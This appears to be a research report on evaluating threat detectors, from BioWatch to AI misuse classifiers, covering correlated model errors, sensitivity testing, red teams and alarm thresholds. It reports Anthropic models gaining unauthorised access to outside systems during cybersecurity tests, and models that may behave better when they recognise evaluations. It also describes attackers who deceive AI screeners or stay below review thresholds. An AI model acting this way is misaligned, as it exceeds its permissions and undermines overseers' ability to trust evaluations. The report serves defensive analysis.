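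No one seems to have published the share of flagged orders that suppliers later clear. *Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) provides indirect evidence that it is very high. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 organisations, mostly DNA suppliers and related companies. Many had never needed to report an order to the authorities, and those that had reported any had done so only once or twice. If a supplier received 100,000 orders a year, flagged 5% and reported two in a decade, it would have reported one in every 25,000 flagged orders. Reports may understate the number of suspicious orders, though, because only four organisations were sure that their procedures required them to tell the FBI. Many flags also concern export licences rather than suspicious customers.

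For honest customers, errors in the two checks should be fairly independent. A vaccine researcher's order matches a pathogen because of the research, which has little to do with how easy it is to verify the researcher's employer. An attacker, however, can prepare for the customer check.

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do the research for this check. They ran five language models with each of two sets of search tools, making ten set-ups, on the profiles of 41 real researchers with simulated orders. The best set-up reached the right verdict 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for two human experts, and cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04. None of these profiles was deceptive. They then tested a fabricated customer from a laboratory whose web address imitated a real Belgian company's. All ten set-ups detected most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the fake laboratory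 as the real company. Those eight set-ups must have included at least four of the five models, so asking another model to confirm the result would probably not have helped. This was only one case, but attackers can look for deceptions that work on several models at once.

### When a second AI model is independent

Language models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so models from different companies may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models from different companies. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they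 gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, though the two models have no publicly known connection.

For a yes-or-no alarm, it matters more how often models are wrong on the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

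effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

By this measure, the nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli chose many sentences on which people also disagree, so models may share fewer errors on clearer cases.

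Choosing models from different families has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. These models made so many errors that many would have coincided by chance. In a detector with very rare false alarms, nearly all joint errors come from the correlation, so diversity should matter more. But if the same correlations applied there, the drop from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the maximum likelihood ratio of the second model only from about 2.8 to 3.8.

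Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, had five models search computer logs for signs of an attack. Of the distinct false positives, 350 were each made by only one or two models, and 19 by four or more. Anand and colleagues suggest that combining models could reduce false alarms.

The models' errors were correlated. When judging whether an alert was real, four or more models wrongly flagged each of 14 log excerpts. Independent errors would have produced about three such excerpts at the false-positive rates the paper reports. In 18 of the 19 widely shared false positives, the models' explanations relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs".

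Anand and colleagues presented some scenarios both as raw logs and in a condensed form. Only one of 75 false positives in these scenarios appeared in both formats. The sample is small, but it suggests that a different view of the evidence may help more than a second model reading the same text.

A second model can make different errors from the first and still be a poor second test. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderation, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Requiring flags from both models would miss at least 54% of harmful content, and accepting a flag from either would flag at least 85% of harmless content. Llama is only about 1.1 times as likely to flag harmful content as harmless content (its likelihood ratio), so its flag adds almost no evidence to OLMo's, even if their errors are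 independent.

An operator can check a proposed second model by running it on a sample of the first model's known false alarms. If it also flags 30% of them, its likelihood ratio as a confirming test is at most 3.3, however well it does on ordinary cases. False alarms are easy to collect, but testing whether both models would miss the same attacks requires examples of attacks.

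## Measuring a detector when real attacks almost never happen

Operators can test these detectors on plenty of harmless cases but few attacks, and often none. They can measure false alarms in daily use because staff can investigate each recorded alarm. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because a missed attack leaves nothing in the detector's log. Hospitals would eventually discover an anthrax release that the air filters had missed, but an AI developer might never learn that its system had helped a user with a weapon.

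### How DHS tested BioWatch

In its 2015 audit of BioWatch, GAO distinguished three levels of testing. Testers can examine a single component, such as the air collector or the DNA test. They can examine a whole detector, which is one collector plus all the laboratory work on its samples. Or they can assess a city's network of detectors, whose chance of catching an attack also depends on the wind and the release site.

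City officials need to know how well the network performs, but nobody can test that directly without releasing live pathogens over a city. In 2015, no chamber existed where testers could safely run even one complete detector with live agents. DHS relied mainly on four narrower tests.

| Test | Part tested | Stand-in for the threat | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | One whole detector | Killed versions of four of the five agents | City pollutants, and decay of the sample during a day on the filter |
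| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Filter washing and DNA extraction | Killed versions of four of the five agents | The rest of the detector |
| Edgewood, 2010 | Collector and filter washing | A harmless bacterium in place of anthrax, and synthetic particles | The other four agents |
| Los Alamos, several years | DNA tests | Purified or copied DNA | Airborne particles, and any organism not on the test panel |

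A simulant, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous agent, may behave differently from the real agent in the air or on the filter. Results for separate components are also hard to combine. If a filter caught 80% of the particles, washing recovered half of those, and extraction released half of their DNA, only a fifth of the original DNA would reach the DNA test, or less if some of the sample were lost between steps.

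GAO accepted that some of these limits were unavoidable. Its more serious criticism was that DHS had no standard for judging the results. DHS said that BioWatch was meant to detect attacks large enough to make 10,000 people ill, and that it could do so. But in 12 years DHS had never worked out how sensitive each detector had to be for this. The Dugway test estimated the lowest concentration a detector could reliably find, but without that figure nobody could tell whether it was low enough.

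DHS officials said computer models filled the gap. Sandia National Laboratories had simulated attacks on cities, but with hypothetical detectors in ideal positions. The models DHS used to choose sites for its collectors included a measured sensitivity, but only for one agent and from a 2004 test of a somewhat different system. None of the models GAO reviewed combined the results of the four tests with the goal of 10,000 casualties.

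For each agent, the models also used a single estimate of the dose needed to infect a person. For anthrax, even the best estimates come from experiments on nonhuman primates. If anthrax is more infectious than the models assume, a release too thin for BioWatch to detect could still make 10,000 people ill.

DHS replied that it already linked test results to attacks through a measure called the fraction of population covered. This is roughly the chance of detecting a simulated attack, with more weight on attacks that infect more people. GAO answered that officials had declined to explain how this measure would show which attacks BioWatch could detect. GAO's objection seems right, because an average over attacks of many sizes doesn't give the chance of catching one above a particular size. DHS nevertheless agreed to set out the uncertainties in a single document by April 2016.

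### Seven conditions for preventing illness

Detecting an attack doesn't in itself save anyone. The National Academies committee that evaluated BioWatch in 2011 listed seven conditions for the system to prevent illness and death:

1. The attack comes through the air, in a place that BioWatch covers, with an agent that it can detect.
2. The weather spreads the agent so that people breathe it in while it is still infectious.
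3. The weather also carries enough of it to the collectors.
4. The collectors and laboratories work properly and report the result in time.
5. Officials correctly conclude that there has been an attack and that the public needs drugs.
6. The drugs work against the agent.
7. Health departments hand them out in time, which could mean reaching several million people within two or three days.

The committee did not put probabilities on these conditions. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, all seven would hold only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). For all seven to hold 90% of the time, each would need a probability of about 98.5%. Improving the collectors and laboratories until condition 4 always held would raise the total only from 48% to 53%.

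The conditions are probably not independent. Wind that carries a pathogen into crowded districts may well carry it to the collectors too, which would make the overall chance higher than 48%. But that chance cannot exceed the probability of the least likely condition.

The committee could not estimate even the technical part of this sequence. Testers at Dugway had exposed the technology behind BioWatch to live agents in a sealed chamber, but the committee never received the results.

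### How much a clean record proves

If a detector's true false-positive rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on r, which is about 3/n for large n. This is the rule of thumb that gave the upper limit for BioWatch's anthrax test. The same reasoning applies to missed attacks.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors |
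|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | 29 attacks |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 59 attacks |
| Sensitivity of at least 99% | 299 attacks |
| False-positive rate below one in 1,000 | About 3,000 harmless cases |
| False-positive rate below one in a million | About 3 million harmless cases |
| False-positive rate below one in 10 million | About 30 million harmless cases |

DHS required Generation 3, the automatic system it cancelled in 2014, to have a false-positive rate of one in 10 million. It did not specify whether this meant per test, per day or something else. If it meant per test, 600 machines each running six tests a day would give about one false alarm every eight years, which a city might well accept. But GAO found that DHS had run only 20 trials per agent in one set of tests and 15 in another. Even 20 trials without a false alarm can't rule out a false-positive rate of 14%,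 more than a million times the requirement.

DHS argued that nobody could verify such a low rate by experiment. GAO suggested using another measure or removing the rate from the list of key requirements. GAO's suggestion is sensible because a buyer can't hold a supplier to a requirement that neither can check.

Software makes large tests much easier. An AI developer can run a classifier on 30 million recorded requests, and if it flags none of them, the developer doesn't have to establish which ones were harmless. But the requests need to be reasonably independent, because 30 million requests from a few thousand people are much weaker evidence than 30 million independent ones.

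Demonstrating high sensitivity takes far fewer trials. If a detector catches 59 attacks out of 59, its sensitivity to attacks of that kind is probably at least 95%. With one miss, the tester would need 93 attacks to support the same claim. But the calculation assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of those the detector will face, and nobody can draw such a sample. A detector that catches killed anthrax 59 times out of 59 in a chamber might still miss live anthrax in a subway station.

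None of BioWatch's 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014 came from an attack, so by the same rule, the chance that such an alarm was real was probably below 3/149, or about 2%. This is an upper limit, and the true chance is probably lower. At BioWatch's rate of about 12 alarms a year, 2% would mean an attack every four years, which is hardly plausible. The limit isn't useful for judging anthrax alarms, because none of the 149 was for anthrax.

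### Planted cases and paid attackers

Evaluators can measure sensitivity without waiting for attacks by inserting known threats among the ordinary cases and counting how many the detector catches. The spiked filters that BioWatch laboratories test are an example. GAO pointed out that they all contain the same concentration, so they can show that a laboratory is performing as well as usual, but not the lowest concentration it could detect. They also can't reveal a broken pump, because the agent never passed through a collector. The simulated genomes that the Nucleic Acid Observatory used to test its software have a similar limit, since they don't pass through the sewer or the laboratory.

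Planted cases are especially useful for revealing that a detector has stopped working. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier. If the classifiers were not checking some of the traffic, sending a known harmful request through it every day would have revealed the problem almost at once.

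Operators can also check whether a detector finds real cases they already know about. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which was found after staff gathered records for METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

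Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But with only four known cases, the scan's true sensitivity could be as low as 47%. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble an incident nobody has found. The original search missed the fourth incident because it did not cover the relevant transcripts, and testing the reviewing model would not have revealed that gap.

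A more demanding method is to hire a red team, people who try to defeat the detector as an attacker would. Red teams can test a whole system while it is in use, including its staff. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from DHS had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. But a red team measures the detector's sensitivity only to attackers with the same skills, time and knowledge of the system as the team. A real attacker might be clumsier or use a method that none of the testers thought of.

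### Difficult harmless cases and new places

Tests with hard negatives show how a detector will perform where false alarms are most likely. Researchers at Los Alamos ran the BioWatch tests on a standard panel of related bacteria and other environmental material. The results apply only to what was on the panel. AI developers can build their panels from real false alarms, but these panels will always lag behind what users are asking.

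Testing in a new place can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a panel. The air at Dugway, in the Utah desert, has little of the pollution found in a city, so testers of Generation 3 added liquid washed from used BioWatch filters. That liquid came from a mixture of places, which diluted anything specific to one of them. When DHS tried the machines in Chicago, those on underground subway platforms malfunctioned more often than the others, possibly because of metallic dust from train brakes. Similarly, detectors of hijacked AI agents did no better than chance when moved from one benchmark to another. A trial in a new place can measure false alarms and breakdowns, but it usually won't include any attacks.

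### Comparing two systems

If a new detector runs beside an established one, each can partly check the other. Suppose two systems monitor the same network for a year. System A finds 40 intrusions and system B finds 30, of which 20 are the same. A caught 20 of the 30 that B found, which suggests a sensitivity of 67%, and B caught 20 of A's 40, which suggests 50%. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60 intrusions. The two systems found 50 between them, so both missed about ten.

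This method works only if the systems miss different intrusions. If neither can detect an intruder who moves slowly, the estimates of both sensitivities will be too high and the estimated total will be too low. The method can't be used for a threat that hasn't occurred, because there are no detections to compare.

### The sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is common enough for hospitals to check an alarm against what happens to patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model sold by Epic, a medical-records software company, to predict sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for it. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

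The AUC in Michigan was 0.63. At the threshold studied, the model raised alarms for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its precision was 12%. The likelihood ratio was only about 2, so an alarm roughly doubled the odds that a patient had or would develop sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a later study at the same university, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model's AUC fell to about chance level when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The model appeared to have been picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicions, such as the tests they ordered.

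Researchers can guard against this by recording each prediction, with its time, before anyone knows the outcome. That also prevents them from choosing a favourable threshold afterwards. But the method requires outcomes to compare the predictions with. The Michigan hospitals had about 2,500 cases of sepsis in the first study, while a city could log its BioWatch results for a century without an attack.

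### GAO's eight practices and AI classifiers

GAO judged the Generation 3 tests against eight practices it had developed with experts in 2013 for testing detectors that give a yes-or-no answer. DHS followed the eighth practice fully, the second not at all, and the other six in part. The right-hand column shows how each practice might apply to a classifier that looks for AI misuse.

| Practice | What happened with Generation 3 | Application to an AI classifier |
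|---|---|---|
| Match the buyer's involvement to the risk it accepts | DHS assessed the risks fully only after the first phase of tests | Give outside evaluators enough access to run their own tests |
| Include users in design and testing | DHS relied on its own experts; a tester described months of training to understand the equipment | Include the staff who review flags and the biologists who trigger them |
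| Define the boundaries of what is being tested | The plan was clear, but its tests of pollutants were weak | State whether a result covers one classifier or everything up to a ban |
| Design the trials statistically | DHS ran too few trials to check the false-positive rate | Easy for false alarms, much harder for attacks |
| Use established measures | The measures had no clear link to the mission | Report sensitivity at a fixed, very low false-positive rate |
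| Look for weaknesses early | The subway problem appeared only in the final trial | Try unfamiliar languages, tools and disguises before release |
| Use tests to refine the requirements | DHS relaxed the sensitivity requirement because of a modelling study | Set a requirement first, then revise it openly |
| Keep testing and learn from failures | DHS cancelled the purchase and recorded the lessons | Test again after each change to the model or classifier |

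All eight apply to software in some form, but the reasons for following them change. GAO's experts wanted early tests because a machine's design gets harder to change as development continues. A developer can change a classifier in a day, so flaws are easier to fix, but test results go out of date quickly. For example, a probe that reads a model's internal activations needs new tests whenever the developer retrains the model.

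GAO wrote its practices for a buyer testing equipment. They don't deal much with opponents who study the detector and adapt, so a developer would also need ongoing red-teaming.

The most important lesson of the BioWatch audit for AI developers is probably to tie requirements to the mission. A 99% block rate on test prompts has the same weakness as Dugway's lowest detectable concentration, because neither figure measures how much harm the system would prevent. A more useful requirement would specify an outcome, such as catching 90% of users who spend a week seeking help with a particular pathogen before they obtain the hardest steps. Red teams could then test the whole process against that requirement.

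### When the absence of an alarm seems reassuring

Developers also have to decide whether their own models are dangerous. In August, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Three METR researchers reviewed that case in October. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

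The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

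A clean evaluation, like a day without an alarm in hospital data, is only as reassuring as the test is sensitive. If an evaluation never raises a false alarm and has a 90% chance of detecting a dangerous model, a clean result cuts the odds of danger to a tenth of what they were. If the chance of detection is 30%, the odds fall by only 30%. Without knowing the sensitivity, evaluators can't tell how much a clean result lowers the odds.

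Anthropic argues, in part, that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. This experience is evidence only to the extent that the company would have noticed such misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation and still be dangerous in use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

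METR had raised similar doubts before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) acknowledged that misaligned reasoning could occur without being obvious in the evaluations, though METR thought this unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on the risk of models automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the evidence was enough to establish this.

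Developers can plant test cases here too, by training a model to hide a harmful aim and checking whether evaluators who don't know the aim can discover it. A failure would be more informative than a success, because an aim that researchers instilled on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

The argument from limited abilities doesn't depend on detecting hidden aims, so it is stronger than an evaluation that found nothing but whose sensitivity is unknown. But it weakens as models improve, and it depends on measuring their abilities correctly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but also considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

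## Choosing the threshold and the response

An official who knows how likely an alarm is to be real still has to decide how to respond. An alarm that is probably false can be worth acting on if the response takes few resources and does little harm, and the threat is catastrophic.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let q be the probability that the threat is real, given the alarm. Acting on a false alarm costs C. Acting on a real one averts harm B, after subtracting the cost of the response. On average, acting gains q × B and loses (1 − q) × C, so it is worthwhile when:

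q > C / (C + B)

Responding to an alarm is justified when the odds that the threat is real, given the alarm, exceed C/B, where C is the harm from responding to a false alarm and B is the benefit of responding to a real threat. Pauker and Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in the 1970s to help doctors decide when to treat a patient who might not have the disease.

Suppose that closing a station entrance for a few hours costs $1 million if the alarm is false (C) and averts $1 billion of harm if it is real (B). Closing the entrance is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 1,001 is real. About one in 1,000 alarms from the one-in-a-million detector is real, so closing the entrance each time would roughly break even. Over 1,000 such alarms, the 999 false ones would cost $999 million and responding to the real one would avert $1 billion of harm.

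The same alarm does not justify a response that costs a tenth of B. If giving antibiotics to the whole city cost $100 million and averted the same $1 billion of harm, at least one alarm in 11 would have to be real to justify the cost. Giving out antibiotics after each of those 1,000 alarms would cost about $100 billion and avert only $1 billion of harm.

Officials often can't quantify the harm from either kind of mistake. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability instead. If q is the probability that a case is real, acting is worthwhile when missing a real case would be more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as acting needlessly. In one of their examples, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. To justify treatment, failing to treat her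 would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and they judge that it isn't. For an alarm that is real once in 1,000 times, officials would ask whether ignoring a real attack would be more than 999 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. They may be able to agree on that without agreeing on the size of either harm.

The rule applies to each alarm, not to the average of all alarms. Suppose 10,000 alarms include ten real threats, and the 1,000 alarms with the highest scores include nine of them. If B is 1,000 times C, responding to all 10,000 alarms roughly breaks even. Responding only to the 1,000 highest-scoring alarms gains about 8,000 times C, because the other 9,000 include only one real threat, too few to justify responding to them. The threshold should therefore be the score at which a response is just worthwhile.

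### Several thresholds for one detector

The alternative to acting now is often to wait for another test. B is then only the extra harm averted by acting now instead of after the result, which may be small if the result is due in an hour and large if it will take a day. Doctors therefore use two thresholds. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains, they do nothing below the lower one, treat without further tests above the upper one, and investigate in between. The right thresholds depend on the treatment as well as the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

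DHS planned something similar for BD21, its proposed replacement for BioWatch. If the sensors raised an alarm and portable equipment then indicated a pathogen, officials could divert the air flow inside a building or block people from entering. They would give out medicines only after a laboratory had confirmed the result. Under BioWatch, officials wait for the laboratory to verify the sample before deciding on any response, according to GAO.

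The table gives invented costs for three responses and the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach if one case in a million is a real threat.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm averted if it is real | Lowest probability that justifies it | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the air flow | $10,000 | $100 million | about 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Close an entrance | $1 million | $1 billion | about 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
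| Give out medicines | $100 million | $1 billion | 1 in 11 | 100,000 |

An alarm from a detector with a likelihood ratio of 990 easily justifies diverting the air flow and barely justifies closing the entrance. Before giving out medicines, officials would also need a positive result from a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of about 100. A single detector therefore needs several thresholds, each tied to a response. If the detector produces a score, a moderate score could divert the air flow automatically and a high score could close the entrance.

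The harm from a false alarm depends on the place as well as the type of response. GAO classes blocking entry as a low-consequence action, which is reasonable for an office building. But James McDonnell of DHS was prepared to close Pennsylvania Station. A false alarm there would do far more harm, so closing the station should require stronger evidence.

### Why vast stakes don't justify every response

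A larger B lowers the threshold for every response, which partly supports the argument that an attack could be so destructive that officials should act on any alarm, however weak. The usual mistake in this argument is to count the whole harm of an attack as B, when closing one entrance would avert only a small part of it. Suppose someone claims that closing the entrance, at a cost of $1 million, could avert $2 trillion of harm. The threshold would then be one in two million. That is below the base rate of one in a million, so under the rule the operator should close the entrance before anyone has run a test, which few people would accept.

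Another mistake is to count the cost of one response instead of all of them. At BioWatch's past rate of about 12 alarms a year, a $100 million distribution of medicines after each alarm would have cost $1.2 billion a year, about 14 times the programme's budget.

The response can also do the same kind of harm as the attack, so high stakes alone do not settle whether to respond. If officials gave an antibiotic to three million people after each alarm and one in 100,000 had a severe reaction, each alarm would make 30 people seriously ill. If only one alarm in 1,000 were real, about 30,000 people would have severe reactions for each real attack, three times the 10,000 casualties of the smallest attack that BioWatch is meant to detect.

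Even an alarm that leads to no response takes up people's attention. On 28 August 2008, the day of Barack Obama's acceptance speech at the Democratic convention in Denver, BioWatch gave a false warning of tularemia at the site. Officials in Denver, the White House and DHS deliberated for six hours before Colorado concluded that there had been no attack. Chris Lindley, who led the state's emergency response, told the Los Angeles Times that hundreds of people had sat in rooms debating quarantine and antibiotics, and called it "wasted time". Those people would have been less available for a real emergency elsewhere in Colorado that day. Frequent false alarms can also lower B by making people slower to respond to a real one.

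Officials may also weigh missed attacks and false alarms by how much blame they would get for each. Mauroni writes that nobody wanted to shut down BioWatch, despite its obvious flaws, because it might one day identify an attack: "Then where would the blame fall?" An official who would be blamed for a missed attack but not for a hundred needless closures will set the threshold lower than is good for everyone else.

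### How review capacity sets the threshold

The rule assumes that someone can act on every alarm that passes the threshold. Suppose instead that a team can investigate only 100 alarms a week and chooses them at random when there are more. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Threats that set off an alarm | Alarms a week | Alarms investigated | Threats that reach an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
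| Very high | 50% | 50 | All | 50% |
| High | 70% | 100 | All | 70% |
| Low | 90% | 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| Very low | 99% | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |

If the threshold is lowered until there are more alarms than the team can review, the detector flags more threats but the system as a whole catches far fewer. The team does better if it reviews the highest-scoring alarms first, but it still reaches only the top 100. It will then catch 70% of threats wherever it sets the official threshold, because the effective threshold is the score of the last alarm it has time to review that week. Higher stakes don't change this result, since the team can review only 100 alarms whether the threat is a stolen password or a pandemic.

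When nearly all cases are harmless, the highest false-positive rate a team can handle is roughly the number of cases it can review divided by the total number of cases. A team that can review 100 cases a week out of a million can handle a rate of about one in 10,000. The wastewater researchers adjusted their threshold to what people could review by requiring a second sighting of each suspicious junction, which cut about 12,000 flags to 14.

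The stakes affect how much capacity is worth buying. Expanding the team from 100 to 1,000 investigations a week would raise the share of threats caught from 70% to 90%. At $200 each, the extra investigations would cost about $9.4 million a year. If there is one attack per decade, they would catch one more attack every 50 years on average, so they are worth the money if catching it averts more than about $470 million of harm. A catastrophic attack would easily exceed that. Someone who thinks the stakes justify a lower threshold should therefore ask for more investigators first.

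Automatic responses, such as sending a suspicious request to a weaker AI model, don't have this limit.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The probability that an alarm is real depends on the base rate, and the US government's attempt to estimate that rate for bioterrorism went badly. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security produced a computer-based assessment of the risk of deliberate release for each of 28 biological agents. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed it and found mathematical errors, needless complexity and a fundamental problem with how the assessment represented terrorists.

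DHS had asked experts for the probability of each choice a terrorist might make and fed the answers into the model, as one might for an earthquake. The National Academies committee objected that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, observe American defences and choose their attacks accordingly. It said the probability that they choose a particular attack should therefore be "an output of analysis, not an input". The committee unanimously recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

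DHS had also normalised the results, publishing only the risk of each agent relative to the others. A relative figure may help officials decide which vaccine to buy first, but they can't use it to set a threshold. An anthrax attack could be ten times as likely as a tularemia attack whether one anthrax alarm in 100 is real or one in 100,000. The committee did not expect precise figures, but said that people managing the risk needed some idea of how large it was.

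The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly criticised DHS's risk assessments for emphasising high-consequence scenarios and taking little account of what was known about adversaries' intentions and abilities. As a result, it argued, the assessments gave no indication of how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats. In terms of the rule, they were more informative about B than about the base rate.

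Officials who lack a reliable base rate can still make many decisions by working with a range of base rates. The table applies the detector with a likelihood ratio of 990 and the three responses above to base rates that differ by a factor of 100. It assumes an independent laboratory test with a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

| Base rate | Real alarms | Divert the air flow? | Close the entrance? | Real alarms after laboratory confirmation | Give out medicines? |
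|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | About break-even | No | 1 in 11 | About break-even |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | About break-even | 1 in 2 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Yes | Yes | 10 in 11 | Yes |

Across the whole range of base rates, diverting the air flow at least roughly breaks even, as does giving out medicines after a positive laboratory test. Giving out medicines on the first alarm alone is not justified at any of these rates. Only the decision to close the entrance depends on the base rate, so two officials whose estimates of it differ by a factor of 100 could still agree on most of the plan.

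To make the remaining decision, officials need a single base rate. This should be the average of the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each is. If the three rates in the table are equally plausible, their average is 3.7 in a million, which is nearly four times the middle rate because the highest rate makes up most of the total. About one alarm in 270 would then be real, and closing the entrance would be worthwhile.

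### Updating the estimate

Intelligence about a possible attack can change the base rate quickly. If a report is 20 times as likely to appear when someone is planning an attack as when nobody is, it multiplies the odds by 20. An alarm that was real once in 1,000 times would then be real about once in 50, which is enough to justify closing the entrance but not giving out medicines. The higher base rate should apply only to the places and dates that the report concerns. Officials who have used the report to raise the base rate can't also use it to confirm the alarm.

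More capable AI is a reason for a slower and less certain increase. DHS officials say that emerging technologies have lowered the barriers to developing biological agents (Bordoloi, 2026), and in November the department described biological threats as "evolving at an unprecedented pace" (Newsroom America). DHS was seeking investment in biosurveillance at the time, and neither statement includes a number.

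A rough way to get an estimate is to split the base rate into the number of people who want to carry out an attack, the share of them who are able to, and the share of those who try. If AI raised the share who are able from 1% to 5% and left the rest unchanged, the base rate would rise fivefold. The increase would be smaller if would-be attackers also lacked materials, money or laboratory skills that AI could not supply. A fivefold increase is well within the hundredfold range above, but it should still change decisions. About 1 in 200 alarms would be real instead of 1 in 1,000, which would make closing the entrance clearly worthwhile.

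AI could also make alarms weaker evidence. If it helped attackers design pathogens that existing tests don't recognise, the detector's sensitivity to real attacks would fall, and so would its likelihood ratio. If attacks became five times as common and sensitivity fell to a fifth of its previous level, the share of alarms that were real would stay the same, but the detector would miss many more attacks. Lowering the threshold would do little to help detect such pathogens, so officials would need a different detector.

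### Attackers who learn the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. If an AI developer reviews every account that makes ten suspicious requests in a week, a careful plotter will make nine. The system will still flag clumsy and harmless users, so its alarms may look much the same while its sensitivity to the most dangerous people falls.

Varying the threshold makes it harder for a plotter to stay below it. Suppose the developer picks 20% of users at random each week and reviews any of them who make three suspicious requests. A plotter who makes nine a week for eight weeks has an 83% chance of being reviewed. The developer would have to review more harmless accounts, but the lower threshold would apply to only a fifth of users each week. Keeping the threshold secret also helps, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it is reasonable.

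Attackers may also want to set off alarms. If a sensor reading closes a station automatically, anyone with a bag of harmless spores can close it, and someone planning a real attack could cause false alarms beforehand to exhaust the responders. This is a reason to require a quick second test before any response the public would notice, even a fairly minor one.

The National Academies committee suggested several ways to model such opponents. In one, the defender invests in visible defences, the attacker chooses the best attack against them, and the defender then responds with whatever those investments have made available. For a detector, this would mean judging the threshold by the attacks people would attempt once they knew about it, rather than by earlier attacks.

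A detector may also deter attacks, a benefit that alarm counts miss. Deterred attacks never trigger alarms, so a detector that prevents them can have the same record as one that was never needed. Suppose that without BioWatch there would be one attack every 50 years, causing $10 billion of harm. If BioWatch deterred one in ten of these attacks, deterrence alone would be worth $20 million a year, a quarter of the $80 million that the system cost to run in 2019. It would have to deter four in ten to pay for itself by deterrence alone.

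There is no good way to measure how many attacks a detector has deterred. A deterred attacker may choose a city without collectors or a pathogen that isn't on the detector's list, which makes the benefit to the country much smaller. Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe about the detector. Public audits that describe its weaknesses may reduce deterrence, but without them officials might go on trusting a system that doesn't work. Deterrence should be considered when deciding whether to run a detector, but it can't justify much spending on its own without evidence that attackers are paying attention.

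### Whether to deploy before the detector is proven

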